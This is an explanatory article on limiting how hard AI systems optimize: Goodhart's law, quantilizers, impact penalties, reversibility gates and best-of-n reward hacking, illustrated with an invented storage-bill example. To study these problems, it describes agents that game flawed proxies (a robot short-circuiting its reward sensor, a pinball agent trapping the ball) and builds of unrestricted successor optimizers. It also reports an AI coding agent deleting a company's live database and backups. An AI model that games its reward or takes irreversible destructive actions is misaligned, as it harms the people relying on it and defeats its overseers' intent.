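# Limiting how hard AI systems optimize and which irreversible actions they may take

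## What a limit on an AI system's choices can act on

Limits on optimization are rules that keep an AI system from pursuing its goal as far as it could. AI safety researchers study them because designers can usually give a system only a measurable proxy for what they want, and when the system optimizes hard for the proxy, the result tends to differ from what the designers intended. Designers can try to write a better goal, or they can accept that the goal contains mistakes and restrict how the system pursues it. They can make the system search less hard, penalize it for the changes it makes, or stop it before it takes an action that nobody can reverse.

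Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that many AI systems of the day optimized mildly only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, and that designers could count on this less and less as the systems improved.

### Agents, actions and proxies

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. There is no agreed definition of an agent, but this one is practical. Under it, an action is one use of a tool.

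The formal vocabulary is older and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets it out in the usual way. A state *s* is the condition of the environment at one moment. The agent observes the state and takes an action *a*, and a transition function *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to taking that action in that state. The agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*), is its rule for choosing actions, and gives the probability of each action in each state. The paper adds a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This matters because measuring how much an agent changed requires some account of what would have happened without it.

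*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the simplest model of choice as arg max, an operation that scores every available action and returns the one with the highest score. The choice therefore depends on the scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses *G* for the true goal, which gives a value to every state of the world, and *M* for the metric that stands in for it. Designers need *M* because they cannot compute *G*. The metric is the proxy objective, the measurable goal that the system receives, which only approximates what its designers want.

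### Why hard selection finds the errors

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article, gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying this way weakens whatever link there was between lines of code and useful work.

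In the most basic mechanism, choosing actions with high proxy scores also favors lucky errors, even if nobody cheats. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, *M* = *G* + ε. An action with a very high *M* probably has both a high *G* and a high ε. If *G* and ε are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an action that scores 10 has a true value of 5 on average. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Because height correlates with ability, the team gets better players than it would by lottery, but they will disappoint a coach who expected the general trend to hold as strongly among the very tallest.

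Disappointment is tolerable, but the same mechanism does more harm when some estimates are much noisier than others, because a search for the highest score then favours the actions the agent knows least about. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a numerical example. Five actions are each worth $10, and the errors in the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Although no estimate is biased, the highest estimate among the good actions will average about $12, and the highest among the bad ones about $96. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one roughly nine times in ten. A wider search makes this worse, since more candidates mean more chances for a large overestimate.

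An agent can use Bayesian statistics to discount suspiciously high scores. If its prior assumptions about values and errors are right, this removes the predictable disappointment. But a person also has to specify the prior, and if it has a large flaw, a wide enough search is likely to find actions that look good because of that flaw.

Choosing the action with the highest proxy score is often right. When the proxy and the goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, for example, that action also has the highest expected value for the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from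 a strong one, under which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) counts only a few attempts to treat the subject mathematically, all of them recent, and adds a version that does not assume independence. The outcome is hard for a designer to predict because the tail is where there are the fewest observations to learn from.

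Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for cases where selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, and where there may be no observations at all. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, making storm damage estimates wrong just when they matter. Demski and Garrabrant find this kind of failure especially worrying because it may not be visible under weak optimization. They also describe causal failures, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain, and adversarial ones, in which another agent manipulates the measure. A cap on search seems to help most clearly with extremal failures. It doesn't fix causal ones, because carrying an umbrella doesn't bring rain at any level of optimization.

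A proxy can also go wrong by leaving something out. Taylor et al. quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Skalse and colleagues showed formally in 2022 that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible for the expected proxy reward to rise while the expected true reward falls. Harm that an action causes but the proxy does not count is a hidden cost.

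### Painting one car pink

A designer who expects hidden harms but cannot list them can restrict how hard the agent searches, how much it changes, or whether it may take irreversible actions. People can easily confuse these because a disaster tends to involve hard search, large changes and irreversible actions at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, separates search from change with a deliberately silly example in which someone asks a very capable AI system to paint one car pink.

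The reference article *Mild optimization* uses the term for a system that, when given the task of painting a car pink, paints it and stops. The system doesn't pursue tiny improvements in its car-painting score, so it has no reason to cover the galaxies in pink cars. A low-impact system paints the car while disturbing as little else as possible, because its objective includes a penalty for other changes. Mildness concerns how hard a system pursues its objective, whatever that objective includes. A low-impact system can therefore still be a maximizer, in which case it will put all its effort into driving its measured impact down to zero.

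A penalty on side effects can still lead to harmful behavior if the system optimizes hard. Taylor et al. imagine a system with such a penalty that uses every resource at its disposal to keep bystanders from noticing it as it goes about its daily tasks. The penalty is a proxy for what people mean by leaving things alone, and hard optimization tends to exploit flaws in it, as it does with any other proxy.

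Mildness without low impact also fails, because a system that isn't trying very hard might find an easy plan with enormous consequences. One such plan is to build a second system that does try hard. This could take the first system little effort, and a definition of mildness that counts only the first system's effort would allow it. *Mild optimization* treats this as the key unsolved part of the problem. The article recommends combining both properties with a small and clearly achievable goal, so that no single part has to be flawless. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, which describes a hypothetical general AI that carries out orders of limited scope, also lists low impact and mild optimization as separate subproblems.

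### Small and final, large and reversible

Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues are more useful than the pink car for considering whether anyone can reverse what a system did. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and there is a vase on the shortest path. In the other, the agent has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can walk around the vase and lose only a little time, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible actions would therefore prevent it from making the omelette.

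Whether an action can be reversed is also a separate matter from its size. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a simple test of whether the starting state is still reachable can't distinguish an agent that breaks one vase from an agent that breaks a hundred, since neither can get back to the starting state. Likewise, the size of an action doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Moving a company's entire archive to cheaper storage touches millions of files, but an engineer can move them all back, while an email to a customer is a few lines of text that nobody can unsend. Deleting a database can take a single instruction. In April 2026, one call from an AI coding agent removed a live database and its backups at the software company PocketOS, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). The hosting provider later recovered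 the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports.

A rule based only on the size of a change will allow some irreversible actions and obstruct some harmless ones. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. If that is typical, a check on irreversible actions would rarely interrupt most agents. The figure calls for some caution because Claude made the classifications, some of the actions may have been simulations, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing things is comparatively easy. Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation, so it would have missed any series of steps that could be undone individually but not in combination.

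### A storage bill

A small example with invented numbers lets us compare the methods on equal terms. A company asks an agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The proxy objective is the amount saved, and the agent chooses one of five actions.

| Action | Base probability | Saving (proxy) | Hidden cost | Reversibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Compress logs | 0.50 | $100 | $0 | 1.0 |
| B. Archive cold files | 0.30 | $300 | $0 | 0.90 |
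| C. Delete duplicates after a snapshot | 0.15 | $400 | $0 | 0.85 |
| D. Delete old volumes without a snapshot | 0.04 | $600 | $500 | 0 |
| E. Delete the backup volume | 0.01 | $900 | $10,000 | 0 |

Cold files are files that people rarely open, a volume is a unit of storage, and a snapshot is a copy of a volume's contents at one moment. An action's base probability is how often a competent engineer with this task would take it, and the five probabilities together form the base distribution. The reversibility score runs from 1, if the earlier situation can be completely restored, to 0, if none of it can. The hidden cost is the company's expected loss from the action, which the savings figure leaves out.

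A maximizer picks E because $900 is the largest saving, and the company ends up $9,100 worse off. The best action is C, which is worth its full $400.

If the agent can see only A, B and C, it picks C, and the company gains $400. If it also discovers D, it switches to D, and the company's net gain falls to $100. If it then discovers E, it picks E, and the company loses $9,100. Only the range of the search differs between these cases; the proxy is the same. The proxy would have passed an ordinary test, since it is exactly right for A, B and C, which make up 95% of what the engineer does.

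D is irreversible but still leaves the company $100 ahead, no worse than compressing the logs. Refusing D does no harm here because C is available and better, but without a good reversible option, refusing it would leave the company worse off. D and E also have the same reversibility score, although E's hidden cost is twenty times D's.

Neither the agent nor its designer can see the hidden-cost column when the agent chooses. If they could, they would subtract the hidden cost from the saving and would not need limits. Each kind of limit therefore has to use other information. Quantilizers, which draw at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions, use the base probabilities. Impact penalties need a measure of how much each action changes the world, which is not in the table. A gate, which allows an action, refuses it or asks a person first, can use the reversibility score.

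A designer can make the decisions in order, starting with those that require the least knowledge of individual actions. The designer first chooses a proxy and thinks hard about what it leaves out. The next decision is how hard the agent should search, since a cap on search needs only a trusted record of ordinary behaviour. The designer then decides whether to penalize the agent for the changes it makes, which requires a baseline to measure them from and a size for the penalty. Finally, the designer works out which actions someone could undo, who could undo them, and which of the remaining actions must wait for a person's approval.

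## Choosing at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions

A quantilizer is an agent that ranks the actions a trusted source might take and picks one at random from the best fraction. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015 and published it in *Quantilizers* (2016). She wanted an agent that does better on its objective than a person would, but stays close enough to ordinary behaviour that disastrous actions remain rare. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives it as an example of a design meant to avoid the effects of Goodhart's law.

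### The procedure

The designer first chooses a base distribution, in which each action *a* has the probability γ(*a*). The agent then ranks the actions by the proxy objective and works down from the top until it has collected a fraction *q* of the base probability. It discards everything below that point and draws one of the remaining actions, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each action above the cut therefore has the probability

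*Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q*,

each action below the cut has probability zero, and the action at the cut gets whatever is left.

In the storage bill example with *q* = 0.1, the agent chooses from the top tenth of the engineer's behaviour, measured by probability rather than by the number of actions on the list. Deleting the backup volume (E) saves the most and has a base probability of 0.01. Deleting old volumes without a snapshot (D) saves the next most and adds 0.04. The remaining 0.05 comes from the 0.15 for deleting duplicates after a snapshot (C). Dividing by 0.1 gives E a probability of 10%, D 40% and C 50%.

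At *q* = 1, the agent discards no actions, so it imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a maximizer, except that it never takes an action with a base probability of zero.

An agent with a model of how people behave can draw a thousand actions from the model, score them and pick at random among the best hundred, so it doesn't need a complete list of actions. In best-of-*n* sampling, a similar method, a language model produces *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing at random from the top fraction *q* takes more computation as *q* gets smaller, because the agent has to draw 1/*q* actions on average to find one that belongs in that fraction.

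### Why the hidden cost has a ceiling

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and this also limits the expected harm. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, which is zero or more, and let *k* be the expected hidden cost of following the base distribution. Then

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = *k*/*q*.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, states that an agent drawing from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant find this appealing because a designer can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it.

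Drawing at random is useful in the storage example because the designer can't tell that C is the best action. Suppose the designer knows only that an engineer's work on this task has an expected hidden cost of $120. C could be responsible for all of it. The engineer takes C 15% of the time, so C would then lose $800 each time. An agent that always takes C saves $400, so its worst-case result is −$400. The worst case is −$100 for always archiving cold files (B), −$140 for always compressing logs (A), and much worse for D and E. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 gains at least $126 on average, wherever the harm lies, because it never more than doubles the probability of any action.

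Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same ceiling on expected harm scores higher on the proxy. Suppose a designer wants the expected harm to be at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, however the harm is spread across the actions. Since all of it might fall on any single action, the agent must not take any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. The agent scores highest within these limits by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its limit allows, then the second, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does. A designer could do better only by knowing something about where the harm is.

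### The storage bill at different values of *q*

At *q* = 0.5, the top half of the engineer's behaviour consists of E, D, C and B, and the quantilizer doubles the probability of each. At *q* = 0.2, only E, D and C remain, with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 75%.

| *q* | Expected saving | Expected hidden cost | Ceiling (*k*/*q*) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $233 | $120 | $120 | $113 |
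| 0.5 | $366 | $240 | $240 | $126 |
| 0.2 | $465 | $600 | $600 | −$135 |
| 0.05 | $660 | $2,400 | $2,400 | −$1,740 |
| 0.01 (always E) | $900 | $10,000 | $12,000 | −$9,100 |

The hidden cost is at the ceiling for most of the table because D and E do all the harm and also save the most money, so both stay in the top fraction until the last row. If harm were unrelated to the ranking, a smaller *q* wouldn't raise the expected hidden cost. The example is therefore a worst case for quantilizers, but a plausible one, since deleting things tends to save more than compressing them.

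The best setting is *q* = 0.5, which gains only $13 over imitating the engineer. Below about 0.47 the quantilizer does worse than imitation, and below 0.29 the company loses money on average. Yet as *q* falls, the expected saving that the agent and its designer can see keeps rising. Demski and Garrabrant compare the accepted level of risk to a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

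### Choosing *q*

Demski and Garrabrant suggest starting from *r*, the expected hidden cost the designer will accept, and setting *q* = *k*/*r*. A company willing to accept $240 per job would set *q* = 120/240 = 0.5.

A designer can also choose the *q* with the best guarantee. The guarantee is the expected saving minus *k*/*q*. Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected saving by $133 and the ceiling on the hidden cost by $120, so the guarantee improves by $13. Lowering it further to 0.2 adds $99 to the saving but $360 to the ceiling, so the guarantee falls. If no value of *q* gives a guarantee above zero, the agent should do nothing.

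Both methods depend on *k*, which is hard to estimate when rare events account for most of it. An engineer takes E in one job out of a hundred, so someone who reviews a hundred past jobs has a 37% chance of finding no cases of it. A reviewer who finds none would probably estimate *k* at about $20, from D alone, when it is really $120. With *k* = $20, the best guarantee is a gain of at least $365, at *q* = 0.2, but the company would lose $135 per job on average.

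### Choosing the base distribution

The usual proposal is to base the distribution of actions on human behaviour. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. It could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease, and a flawed objective might rate this plan highly. A distribution based on what medical researchers do would give the plan a tiny probability, which a quantilizer could raise by at most a factor of 1/*q*.

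The distribution needs some variety. A very accurate model of one engineer might predict a single action with near certainty, and then the top half of the distribution is that same action. A distribution can also be too wide. If every possible action gets the same probability, the distribution gives no reason to trust any of them, and a guarantee relative to it means little. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also cover quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution.

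Because the ceiling is a multiple of *k*, a quantilizer inherits the dangers of its base distribution and can make them worse. The engineer in the storage example deletes the backup volume in one job out of a hundred. If the company takes away her permission to do this, E disappears from the base distribution and the other probabilities rise slightly to make up for it. Imitation is then worth $206 instead of $113, and the best *q* falls to about 0.19, where the quantilizer is worth $337. Removing this one action does far more good than adjusting *q* did. However, the company has to know something about E to remove it, such as that nobody can undo it, and the quantilizer was supposed to work without such knowledge.

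People also take risky actions selectively. An engineer might delete an old volume only after asking colleagues whether they still use it. If the base distribution records how often she deletes volumes, but not what she checked first, a quantilizer may delete them without checking. Deletion will then be riskier for the agent than her record indicates. A better base distribution would give the probability of each action in the situation the agent faces, but estimating that takes far more data.

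### When there are many steps

If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the ceiling of 1/*q* doesn't hold for the whole task. Each step can make an action 1/*q* times as likely, and these factors multiply, so a particular sequence of *T* actions can become (1/*q*)<sup>*T*</sup> times as likely. With *q* = 0.5 and 20 steps, a sequence can become more than a million times as likely.

Suppose a company keeps a copy of its customer records on each of three servers, and an agent cleans up one server at a time. An engineer would delete each copy with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Deleting a copy saves the most money and does no harm as long as another copy survives, but losing all three costs $1 million. The engineer loses all three with probability 0.001, for an expected cost of $1,000. An agent that quantilizes each cleanup with *q* = 0.1 always deletes the copy, because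 deletion makes up the whole top tenth of the engineer's actions. It is certain to lose all three, so its expected cost is $1 million, 1,000 times the engineer's.

The alternative is to quantilize whole plans or policies. The agent considers complete plans for all three servers, ranks them by total saving and draws from the top tenth. It then has a 1% chance of choosing the plan that deletes every copy, so the expected cost is $10,000, ten times the engineer's. The agent also saves less, because it deletes 1.29 copies on average, while the step-by-step agent deletes all three.

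A designer could get the same overall ceiling by making each step milder, but with many steps the agent would then do little except imitate. Keeping the factor at 10 takes a *q* of about 0.46 per step over three steps and about 0.98 per step over 100. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over complete plans, and people have much less experience with those than with single actions.

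The multiplication matters only when harm depends on a combination of actions. If the company runs the storage job ten times and the losses add up, the expected hidden cost at *q* = 0.5 is $2,400, still twice the engineer's $1,200. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* builds on an assumption of this kind. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward, looks for the best policy as a whole, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Assuming that costs add up over the steps would exclude the case of the three copies, where no single deletion does any harm.

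### When the proxy also misses benefits

So far we have assumed that everything the proxy leaves out is harmful or neutral. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption. He writes the true value of an action as *U*(*a*) + *I*(*a*), where *U* is the proxy and *I* is the value the proxy doesn't count, which may be positive or negative. He assumes that the average of *I* over people's demonstrations is at least −*k*. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the stated objective only if the demonstrations show it.

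The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how large the uncounted value can get in each direction.

| Limits on the uncounted value | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *b* | Quantilizer | Expected proxy value − *k*/*q* − *b*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Never below −*m*, no upper limit | Imitation or full optimization, whichever guarantee is higher | Expected proxy value under imitation − *k*, or highest proxy value − *m* |
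| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Expected proxy value under imitation − *k* |

Taylor's original result is the first row with *b* = 0. The extra term is needed because hidden benefits in the base distribution can offset hidden harm. Suppose that compressing the logs also makes them faster to search, which is worth $100 to the company and isn't counted in the savings. The engineer compresses logs half the time, so her average uncounted value improves from −$120 to −$70. A designer who sees only the −$70 and applies the simple ceiling will expect a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 to lose no more than $140 in uncounted value. But the quantilizer never compresses logs, because that action is in the bottom half of the ranking. It therefore loses the benefit while still causing the harm, and its average uncounted value is −$240. With the extra term, the ceiling is $140 + $100 = $240, which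 matches the actual loss.

In the second row, the designer knows the worst possible loss. If no action could cause more than $500 of hidden harm, always taking the action with the highest saving would guarantee at least $400, and there would be no reason to optimize less. If the worst loss is $10,000, full optimization guarantees only −$9,100, and imitation is better. A quantilizer with *q* strictly between 0 and 1 never has the best guarantee here.

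If hidden harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, any departure from imitation could be arbitrarily bad. An agent that departs from imitation must take some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The first action could do huge hidden harm, which a huge hidden benefit from the second offsets in the demonstrations. According to MIRI, Taylor had already shown a related weakness, which is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

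For a narrow job such as cutting a storage bill, it seems reasonable to assume that the proxy misses few large benefits. That assumption is much harder to defend for a broad task such as running a company, because ordinary business decisions can have large benefits and harms that the objective leaves out.

Carey's analysis also counts against maximizing a weighted sum of imitation and optimization, a common way to combine them. An agent that does this may settle on a single action. If the actions form a continuous range, any single action has a base probability of zero, so nothing limits the hidden loss.

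### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified video-game and robotics tasks. In each, the agent received a flawed proxy, and Carey measured its true performance separately. He compared quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | True performance | Demonstrations | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
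|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper-RR | Average forward lean | Time plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise little difference |
| Video Pinball-RR | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

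These tasks take many moves, so Carey quantilized whole episodes. He ranked the recorded human games by the proxy, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate those games. He played the Mountain Car games himself, and he and a student volunteer produced the Hopper data in about four hours. His counts for himself and the volunteer add up to 3,735, a hundred fewer than the total he gives. The pinball games came from an existing public collection. Carey lists values of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5 in his description of the method, but he also reports results for 0.1 and 0.01.

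The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. This is a success, since the maximizers scored well on the proxy but badly on what Carey actually wanted. The results against imitation are much weaker, because the quantilizers were clearly better on only one task, at one setting, and somewhat worse on the other two. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates the results if imitation counts as a baseline.

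The results also don't match the theory. Quantilizers did best on Hopper, but only the pinball task satisfies the assumption behind the guarantee, because its uncounted value is never positive. Forward lean happened to correlate with good performance in the human Hopper games, so the games with the most lean were also better to imitate.

Carey names two sources of error that the theorems ignore. The agent has only a sample of the base distribution, and the network only approximates the quantilizer. The amount of data probably matters a great deal. At *q* = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 Hopper games, nine Mountain Car games and four pinball games. In pinball, lowering *q* didn't clearly raise the proxy score, so the trained networks were probably poor copies of the quantilizers in the theorems. A small *q* therefore has a practical drawback besides the higher ceiling, because it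 throws away most of the examples that the agent could learn from.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied the idea to agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In their example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. A maximizer would stay in the shower. Their quantilizing agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, and stays there. This differs somewhat from Taylor's version because the agent chooses evenly among the states that qualify, and its cutoff is a reward level rather than a fraction of a trusted distribution.

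Suppose that a fraction *p* of the states are corrupt, that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most *p*/(1 − δ). Any other choice gives a true reward of at least δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ(1 − *p*/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √*p*, which guarantees a score of at least (1 − √*p*)². If *p*, the fraction of corrupt states, is 0.1%, the agent is guaranteed to come within about 0.06 of a perfect score. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can fall short by almost 1. The result requires an environment in which high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state and remain there.

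Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The agents included Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and a softmax version that chooses more randomly. The researchers ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps per run.

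| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The numbers are average true rewards. The quantilizing agents did better than Q-learning in every case, often by a wide margin, and they did best when there were several good tiles for each bad one. With a single goal tile, the theoretically recommended threshold of 0.8 gave only 0.049. Choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would have averaged about 0.45, so the agent doesn't seem to have done that in most runs.

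Results also varied widely around the averages. With two goal tiles, the standard deviation was above 0.4 at every threshold. This is expected if an agent draws once and then stays where it is, because each run goes either well or very badly. A low average risk is therefore not very reassuring if a bad draw can't be undone.

Randomness alone doesn't protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and many others all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks among the actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks evenly between the two states has a 50% chance of ending up there. Similarly, thousands of policies may score highly because they all collect the same false reward, and choosing among them at random doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by choosing among policies that collect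 their rewards from different states. They offer the method for theoretical purposes only, since it requires far too much data and computation. A base distribution of human behaviour handles part of this problem differently. If an engineer deletes the backup volume 1% of the time, the total probability of deletion is 1% whether there is one command for it or a hundred.

### Is a quantilizer only a weak optimizer?

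One critic has argued that quantilization adds nothing to the older idea of letting a perfect optimizer choose but restricting how much it can output. In a long list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, a plan from the top fraction *q* will usually appear within the first few multiples of 1/*q* entries, and giving its position takes roughly log₂(1/*q*) bits. An optimizer that can output slightly more bits than that can therefore do as well as the quantilizer. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the quantilizer can also do as well as the restricted optimizer. At *q* = 0.001 the agent has about 10 bits of choice, and even a few bits may be enough to select something dangerous, such as a short program that itself optimizes without limit.

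The argument is right about how much choice the agent has, but what a given number of bits can do depends on the base distribution. In the storage example, making E certain takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, because an engineer does it 1% of the time. A plan that people would carry out with a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup> takes 50 bits to make certain, and an agent with 10 bits can raise its probability only to 2<sup>−40</sup>. The critic's equivalence depends on short programs being common in the base distribution, which may not be true of a record of engineers' actions.

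The "few more bits" also matter more than the phrase suggests, because each additional bit doubles the upper bound on the hidden harm. Twenty additional bits multiply that bound by about a million, so two agents can be equivalent up to a constant number of bits and still differ enormously in how much harm they might do. The objection does show that a moderate *q* can't be treated as safe by itself, and a designer who draws plans from a generic distribution over programs should take it seriously.

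### Building a successor that does not quantilize

Demski and Garrabrant raise the problem that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. Its objective contains only the proxy, and a successor that maximizes the proxy would score very well.

MIRI answers that building a maximizer may be a good way to get a high score but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. The agent draws from ordinary actions, so if people hardly ever hand a task over to an unrestricted maximizer, the agent will hardly ever do it either. If an engineer would do so once in a million jobs, an agent with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000. The ceiling on expected harm also covers any harm the successor does, because that counts as part of the harm of building it.

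This answer depends on what people ordinarily do, and engineers now routinely start automated agents. If an engineer hands one storage job in twenty to a program that cuts costs as far as it can, and doing so has the highest expected saving, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 will hand every job to that program. The designer would have to remove such actions from the base distribution or make sure the program has limits of its own.

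## Limiting optimization in trained language models

A language model provides the base distribution that a quantilizer needs. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and anyone running it can sample as many continuations as they like. Because the model learned from text that people wrote, these probabilities roughly estimate what a person would write next. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests prompting a model to describe how a good person would do a task and using its answers as the base distribution. The post acknowledges that this may go wrong, since a person who only thinks of himself as good fits the same prompt.

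The proxy objective is usually the score from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. Developers can use the scores to choose one of several answers the model generates, or to train the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases, limiting optimization means limiting how far the probabilities of answers move from those of the base model, the model before this selection or training.

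### Keeping the best of *n* answers

Best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as it was under the base model. An answer can win only if it appears among the *n* independent draws, and one with base probability *p* appears with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ *np*.

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most *n* times that of the base model, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

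Best-of-*n* and quantilization differ in how they weight answers below the top of the ranking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, rank all answers by proxy score on a scale *u* from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of an answer at position *u* by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. This factor is *n* at the very top and falls smoothly below it, whereas a quantilizer applies the same factor to every answer in its top fraction.

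In the storage example, suppose a model proposes five actions, each drawn with the engineer's probabilities, and a program picks the one with the largest saving. The program deletes the backup volume (E) if any of the five draws is E, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> = 4.9%. It deletes old volumes without a snapshot (D) if D is drawn and E isn't, which has a probability of 0.99<sup>5</sup> − 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 17.7%. The expected hidden cost is about $579, with $490 from E and $89 from D.

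| Method | Expected saving | Expected hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $233 | $120 | $113 |
| Best of 2 | $311 | $238 | $74 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | $366 | $240 | $126 |
| Best of 5 | $421 | $579 | −$158 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | $465 | $600 | −$135 |

Best-of-*n* does nearly as much harm as the matching quantilizer and saves noticeably less. This fits Taylor's result that no strategy with the same ceiling on harm scores higher on the proxy than a quantilizer. In this example, drawing even two samples leaves the company worse off than imitation.

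### What happens as *n* grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base model's ordinary output, then optimized the proxy and measured the real reward. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues summarize the result as a roughly quadratic curve, with the real reward rising and then falling as optimization increases.

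Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-*n*, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy while true performance gets worse). That name slightly overstates the theorem, which also allows the true reward to keep rising. The true reward can also fall from the start, as in the storage bill example. Because it changes direction at most once, a designer can search for the best *n* on a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a more expensive judge. But a disaster too rare to appear in the sample won't affect the chosen *n*.

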